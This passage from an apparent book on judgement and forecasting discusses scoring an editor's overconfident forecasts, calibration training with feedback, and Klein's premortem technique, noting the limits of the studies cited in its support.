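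Giving every book a 50 per cent chance would have scored 0.25, and 60 per cent would have scored 0.24. The editor picked more successes than failures but was so overconfident that the forecasts scored worse than giving every book an even chance. Ten books are too few to prove a lasting fault, but the same pattern across fifty would be hard to attribute to chance.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions, with detailed feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. The participants improved considerably, and nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It carried over to some related tasks but not others, so an editor who learns to judge profits may still be overconfident about prizes. A record is also better evidence about the forecaster than about any one leap, and someone who makes one big bet every ten years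 will never have much of a record.

### The premortem

A team runs Klein's premortem just before committing to a plan. The leader asks everyone to imagine that the plan has gone ahead and failed completely. Each person spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading out one reason at a time until all are listed. The team then looks for ways to strengthen the plan. Because the exercise assumes the plan has failed, people can mention a weakness without seeming disloyal. Writing before talking also gives the first speaker less influence on what the others think of.

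Klein (2007) supported the method with a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, writing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for it. But the study measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether the reasons were correct. Its results also suggested that the effect depends on whether people treat the outcome as certain, not on whether they place it in the past or the future.

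Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem more directly by asking 178 students to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons or criticising it did. Lower confidence would help people who are too confident, as planners often are, but the experiment didn't show that the students' confidence became more accurate or that the plan improved.

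The reasons people give in a premortem are mostly intuitions too. Some may be compiled, as when an engineer has watched several projects fail because a supplier was late. Others are leaps, and a premortem of almost any plan, even one that would have succeeded, will produce a long list of them. A team that drops an idea because the list is long makes the same mistake as the geologists who rejected Wegener. It does better to look for a cheap way to test each of the most worrying reasons, for instance by placing a small order with the supplier to see whether it arrives on time.
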